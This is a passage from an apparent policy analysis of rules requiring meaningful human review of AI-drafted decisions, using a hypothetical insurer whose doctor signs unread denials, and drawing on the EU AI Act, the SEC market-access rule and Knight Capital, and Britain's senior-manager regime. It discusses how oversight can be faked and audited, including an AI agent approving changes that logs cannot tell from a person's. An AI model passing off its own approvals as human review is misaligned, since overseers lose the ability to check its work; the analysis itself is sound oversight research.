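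A rule against *sole* reliance therefore gives companies a reason to employ a nominal reviewer. By paying one person to sign its refusals, the insurer can argue that the law doesn't apply. Without the rule, it might send them out unsigned, and everyone would know that no doctor had read them. Green makes this objection to human oversight, and the Uber case supports it to some extent, since Uber won its first round in court by pointing to a team of people.

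The objection is weaker against a rule with a demanding test of what the human must do. Suppose a law applied the standard in the European guidelines to each refusal, with SB 947's penalty of $500. The insurer would owe $570,000 for one day's 1,140 unread files, compared with an assumed $11,400 a day for 19 more doctors. It would hire the doctors or slow the agent down, even though the law didn't mention its workflow. So the test of human involvement matters more than whether a statute regulates decisions or designs. A court could infer the breaches from the staff list, as it could under SB 1120.

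A rule about decisions still leaves some cases out. It can't be broken until a decision has been made about somebody, so an official who sees the insurer's staffing plan in advance can't use the rule to stop it. It seldom applies to the supplier whose screen has no way to refuse a draft. It also doesn't cover the housing agency where seven clerks each understand one part of an application, because the clerks are really involved and these laws apply only to automated decisions.

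A rule about designs is hard for the people affected to invoke. A dismissed employee, for example, can't know how many cases the reviewer had that week. A rule about decisions lets her complain about the dismissal itself, which she does know about. The Platform Work Directive combines the two kinds of rule by giving workers a right to reasons and review and imposing staffing duties on platforms. The revised clause would probably need to do the same.

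The Californian drafts also suggest how a legislature would change that clause. Both bills kept the requirement that a human take part but lost the one that would have taken up the human's time, which was an independent investigation in one bill and the actual exercise of judgement in the other. In the revised clause, the words most likely to be cut would be "enough time and skill to form an independent view", and without them the insurer could keep its one doctor.

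## How a prohibition could be enforced

Even if a legislature kept those words, somebody would have to prove that the doctor had not formed her own view. Her log can't show this, because an approval after six minutes of reading leaves the same entry as one given without opening the file. Software companies have the same problem, even though they keep more detailed records than most employers.

### What an approval records

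In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation for four AI coding tools with the terms of seven providers. The documentation covers what an agent may do and who must approve it, while the terms cover who is responsible for the result. Farrag and Saber followed a change to a program through nine events, from the assignment of the task to the release of the finished code, and at each event looked for who had to check the work and what record remained.

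As Treude found, the customer usually has to check the output, but the terms never tie this duty to a particular event, such as an approval. Farrag and Saber found no record in the documents they collected that would show whether the customer had checked the output. GitHub is a platform where programmers store and review code. According to its documentation, GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change or only commented on it, or what the reviewer looked at. The log also goes back only 180 days.

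Cursor, a coding tool, lets customers have an agent approve changes that it rates as low-risk, while Cursor's terms leave the customer responsible for evaluating every suggestion. Judging by the available documentation, nobody could tell such an approval from a person's. GitHub's log has a field that marks AI agents, but Farrag and Saber found no page stating that the field covers these approvals, which may be made under a user's own account or a shared team account. GitHub announced a similar option in September 2026, switched off by default.

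This evidence comes from documents and doesn't show what programmers do. The paper is a preprint, and other readers overturned five of its eight original claims that a vendor had left something undocumented. Farrag and Saber may therefore have missed a record of checking. They also cite a study of code written by agents, in which Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 pull requests by hand and found no visible reason for the decision in a third of the rejected ones.

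A law could require reviewers to write down their reasons. Farrag and Saber mention the objection that reading leaves no trace of its own, so a compulsory record would show that reviewers complied with the rule, not that they used judgement. The objection would hold if the insurer had its agent write the doctor's reasons for her, which it could easily do. An inspector therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the approval contains.

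### Signs that somebody read the file

*Time per decision* is the easiest to collect. If the doctor approved a denial after 18 seconds, she almost certainly hadn't compared a medical record with a policy. A longer time proves much less, because she could open ten files at once and let the clock run on all of them, or the insurer could disable the "approve" button for six minutes. An inspector should check whether the times vary with the work, since an 80-page record usually takes longer to read than a two-page one. If every file takes six minutes and five seconds, something other than reading probably determines the time.

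*Reversal rates*, the share of drafts that reviewers change, are harder to interpret, because a low rate may only mean that the agent's drafts are good. An insurer could also raise its rate by giving reviewers a quota or a few obviously bad drafts to reject. Comparisons are more useful. If the insurer assigns files at random, and one doctor changes 4% of the drafts while her colleague never changes any, an inspector has reason to question both. The inspector could also look at appeals. Suppose reviewers change 1% of the drafts, but 40% of the patients who appeal win. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is surely below 40%, but the reviewers are probably missing many mistakes. An insurer could hide this by making appeals difficult.

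*Workload* is more reliable because it depends on payroll and output, which organisations also record for other purposes. An insurer could still fake it by listing doctors who spend their hours on other work.

*Access to the source material* can settle whether a person made the judgment. A doctor who refused an operation without opening the scan can't have judged the case for herself. But software can open every document automatically, so the inspector would also need to know whether she scrolled through the scan or only had it on her screen.

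The inspector can directly test *power to stop the process*. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists one check for whether a human can take control at any time and another for whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. A switch that works in a demonstration may still be useless if a doctor loses her bonus for pressing it. The inspector should therefore ask who last used it and what happened to that person afterwards.

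A determined organisation could fake any of these signs, but it would be hard to fake all of them consistently. The organisation would have to falsify records, and the reviewers would know. Protecting doctors who report that they can't read their files may help an inspector more than adding another column to the log.

### One hundred planted errors

An inspector can also test reviewers by planting mistakes in their work. In a hypothetical audit, he prepares 100 draft denials for fictional patients, each with an error that a competent doctor should notice. One draft, for example, gives "no sign of injury" as its reason, although the patient's record includes a scan showing a fracture. He mixes five drafts into a reviewer's work on each of 20 days, and she catches the errors in 12 of the 100.

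Her observed rate is 12%, but another 100 errors might have given a slightly different result. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.12, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. If the inspector repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals he calculated this way would contain the true share of errors she catches. Even if that share were 20%, she would miss four errors in five.

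Catching only 12 of 100 errors is alarming, but the result doesn't show why the reviewer missed the rest. The insurer's doctor, who has time to read 60 of her 1,200 files, would catch about five of the 100 if she noticed every error in the files she read and none in the others. A reviewer who catches 12 may read a larger share of her files, or she may spot a few crude mistakes at a glance. The errors may also be too hard to spot. The people who tested Anthropic's coding agent missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

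The inspector could test these explanations by giving the same files to similar doctors, with the full record and six minutes for each file. If they caught 70 of the errors, the working conditions probably caused the reviewer's poor result. If they caught only 15, extra time would hardly help, and the insurer might be asking for something that doctors can't do.

The test also needs drafts without errors, because a doctor who rejected every draft would catch all 100 mistakes. If the doctor caught 12 of the 100 mistakes but also rejected 12 of 100 sound drafts, her result would be no better than chance.

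An insurer could cheat by warning its staff, giving the planted files to its best doctor, or using software to find them. Fictional patients are easy to recognise if none of them has a previous claim. The inspector should therefore write the errors, model them on mistakes from the insurer's past denials, and choose which reviewers receive the files and on which days. The insurer must also make sure that no planted case leads to a real payment or letter.

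A good result would not prove that the reviewer can answer for her decisions. She might notice that a draft contradicts a scan without having considered whether the patient needs the operation. The inspector should therefore also briefly check her understanding of a few real files she signed.

### A checklist the insurer would pass

Tests like these are expensive, so regulators may prefer a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has been trained and whether she has been warned about trusting the software too much. In an experiment, researchers would watch overseers at work and record whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly.

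Experiments measure what matters under the law, but Langer and colleagues point out that they require specialists and that a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. But without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why it was the best possible.

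They suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This wouldn't catch the insurer. Its doctor can refuse any draft, and the insurer could easily train her and warn her about automation bias, so the checklist would give a clear but wrong result, and no experiment would follow. It would be better to add the workload calculation to every checklist and to run experiments where the ratio is high or a mistake would do serious harm. Some inspections should also be random, because an organisation that knows what triggers an experiment can stay just below that threshold.

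Langer and colleagues wrote with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in mind. The article requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

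Dividing the duties this way is sensible, but neither article mentions time. Even if the provider supplied an excellent screen and the deployer assigned a well-trained doctor, the doctor might still have only 18 seconds per file. Article 26 says that overseers need "necessary support", which a court could interpret to include enough colleagues. Even that requirement might not apply to the invented insurer, because the Act's list covers pricing in health insurance but not the handling of claims.

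Article 14 of the EU AI Act is most specific about systems that identify people from their faces or bodies, requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can easily check that two names were recorded, but both people may have approved the match out of habit. Governments may drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a wrong match in those fields can lead to someone being locked up.

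### Brokers and their customers' orders

Long before AI agents, American stock markets had to deal with decisions made too fast for human review. A broker sends orders to an exchange under its own identifier. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds use that identifier to send orders directly, without any check by the broker. The law made the broker responsible for every trade, but the broker might not know what its customer was doing and might be unable to stop it.

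The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this "naked" access with its rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). In the SEC's announcement (2010), its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared naked access to lending a car to a friend who has no licence. The commission calculated that if a program placing 1,000 orders a second went wrong and nobody noticed for two minutes, it could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million, assuming 300 shares an order and $20 a share. Under the rule, the broker must have safeguards that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed a preset limit or appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker alone must control these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

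The trading rule forbids an arrangement before it has caused any harm, as a ban on unaccountable designs would. It holds people accountable for the limits on orders and doesn't require anyone to understand each order, since nobody could. This works for trading because an order that is too large is a problem no matter who placed it. An insurer could not use a similar limit to determine which patients need an operation.

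The first firm the commission punished under the rule was Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. Old code on the eighth server could no longer recognise when it had filled an order, so on 1 August it kept sending more orders. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

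Employees had several chances to prevent or limit this. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but staff didn't generally read such messages. Senior employees saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

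The annual certification hadn't helped either. The chief executive was supposed to certify that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but the statement he signed in March 2012 said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed reports to him with a similar mistake. Each signer relied on others below them, much as the insurer relies for its refusals on a doctor who relies on the agent.

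The firm's internal reviews had not done so either. Compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. They also disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. Langer and colleagues fear that checklists for human oversight will have the same problems.

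The case is still encouraging for supporters of a ban in one respect, because the commission could show that the required controls were missing without having to find out what anybody had been thinking. They had been missing since July 2011, so an inspector could have found the breach more than a year before the losses. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings.

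Fines under the rule totaled about $80 million in its first ten years, according to an article in Law360 (2021). Another complaint in the article is that firms had to learn what the commission meant by "reasonably designed" controls from one enforcement case after another. A ban that required "enough time" for review could cause the same problem unless a regulator published the times required for common kinds of decisions.

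### Managers with named responsibilities

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime tries to make individuals accountable for how financial firms work. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator must approve most senior managers before they start. Under the "Duty of Responsibility", regulators can punish a manager if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

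The closest case to a badly supervised workflow involves Carlos Abarca, who was chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that an outside company was to run, and the move went badly wrong. According to the Bank of England, Abarca hadn't obtained enough assurance that the company was ready, or properly considered whether to investigate further before he reassured the board. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). An insurer's system owner who accepted a supplier's word about an AI agent could be in the same position.

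Such cases are rare. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that the only enforcement action in the regime's early years was a £642,430 fine in 2018 for Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, over his response to a whistleblower. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later released figures on closed cases against senior managers, showing that it had imposed a penalty or public censure in two and taken no formal action in 28. The law firm HSF Kramer dates these figures to the period since 2022. Another law firm, Ashurst, found in late 2024 that the FCA had never acted against anyone under the rules on managerial oversight. As of May 2026 there had still been no case under the Duty of Responsibility, according to Mondaq's *The King’s Speech*.

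These numbers don't prove that the regime has failed, because managers may take more care when a document states their responsibilities, which would leave less to punish. Mondaq reports that people in the industry generally consider the regime a good way to define responsibilities and improve governance. But naming a manager in a document doesn't lead to a penalty by itself. A regulator has to show that the manager's steps were unreasonable, and in a large firm a committee or an adviser has usually approved them. The manager who gave one doctor 1,200 files would be easier to penalize, because nobody could reasonably have thought that the doctor would read them.

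The regulators now want to lighten the regime. On 22 October 2026 they proposed to let firms simply notify them of some senior appointments and to end the yearly certification of less senior staff, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports. They expect firms to save about £2 billion over ten years. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) adds that they accept some increase in risk. They would also abolish the role of "other overall responsibility" at firms that only the FCA regulates, because firms have used it as a catch-all. Abarca held that role at TSB, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, but the change would not apply there because banks answer to both regulators. A ban on unaccountable designs would probably also tempt firms to give one executive every duty that nobody else wanted.

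### Approval beforehand or inspection afterwards

A regulator could require organisations to get approval before they automate consequential decisions. An official would have rejected the insurer's original plan in minutes, before any patient received a letter. But the official would review only the design submitted, and would not see a workload that grew in small steps afterwards unless each increase required a new application.

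Approval also takes time. The FCA (2026) reports that it decides 99.7% of applications from senior managers within the three-month legal limit. An AI supplier may update its product several times in that period, and an official would find a workflow harder to assess than one person's career. British regulators are moving away from prior approval even for people. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the banking regulator's proposals would reduce applications by about 43%.

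Inspection afterwards costs less and shows how people work in practice, but it can come too late, as it did at Knight. A reasonable compromise is to require prior approval only where refusals take effect at once and are hard to undo. Other organisations could tell the regulator how many decisions they make, how many reviewers they employ, how many hours those reviewers have and how long a review takes. The regulator could then calculate whether the reviewers have enough time, and inspect the organisations with the largest shortfalls first. An organisation that lied about its figures would be easier to punish than one whose estimates were too optimistic.

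The burden of proof matters just as much. Parliament first planned to make British senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect. That was probably fair, because a manager could lose a career over records that the firm controls. An organisation has less reason to object to bearing the burden, since it keeps the logs and the staff lists. Once an inspector or a patient had shown that software drafted a refusal, the law could require the insurer to prove that a person had been able to judge it, much as SB 947 shifts the burden to employers. Without such a rule, an insurer would be better off keeping no records.

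### Penalties, remedies and small organisations

A penalty has to exceed what an organisation saves by breaking the law. On the earlier figures, the insurer saves $11,400 a day by not hiring 19 more doctors, or $2.85 million over 250 working days. If an inspector discovers the breach after five years, the insurer will have saved $14.25 million, and a fine of $12 million, like Knight's, would leave it better off. The regulator could instead take the whole saving and add a penalty. Under the AI Act, fines for breaches of the oversight duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Daily penalties that continue until the organisation fixes the problem would give it a reason to act quickly.

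Fines usually go to the state, but a firm can be fined and also compensate the people affected. After TSB's IT failure, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and it also paid customers £32.7 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The failure affected 5.2 million customers, so the payments averaged about £6 each, though many had probably suffered only inconvenience.

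The insurer's patients would need proper reviews as well as money. Its doctor signs about 285,000 denials a year without reading them, and reviewing them all properly would take 28,500 hours, or most of a year for twenty doctors. The regulator should therefore order the insurer to review urgent treatment first, write to everyone else to say that no doctor had read their file, and offer a prompt review to anyone who asks. If the insurer couldn't keep up, the regulator could make it pay the smaller claims without a review. Some of those patients wouldn't have been entitled to the money, but the insurer created the backlog and can best afford the mistaken payments.

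Small organisations would find the rules harder to follow. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance may deter small firms from using AI at all, because they can't afford a department to handle it. Inspectors would also learn less from testing them. If a clinic's only doctor catches one of ten planted errors, the 95% interval for her detection rate runs from about 2% to 40%, so she might be reading hardly anything or catching nearly half the errors. An audit with 200 planted files would take about 20 hours of her time. An inspector would learn more in less time by spending an afternoon with her and asking about a few real cases.

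Lawmakers often excuse small firms from such duties, usually measuring size by revenue or assets. British regulators do this to decide which financial firms must meet their stricter standards. Revenue and assets would be poor tests here, because a company with five employees and a capable AI agent could decide a million applications a year. Any exemption should depend on how many people an organisation makes decisions about and how much those decisions can hurt them.
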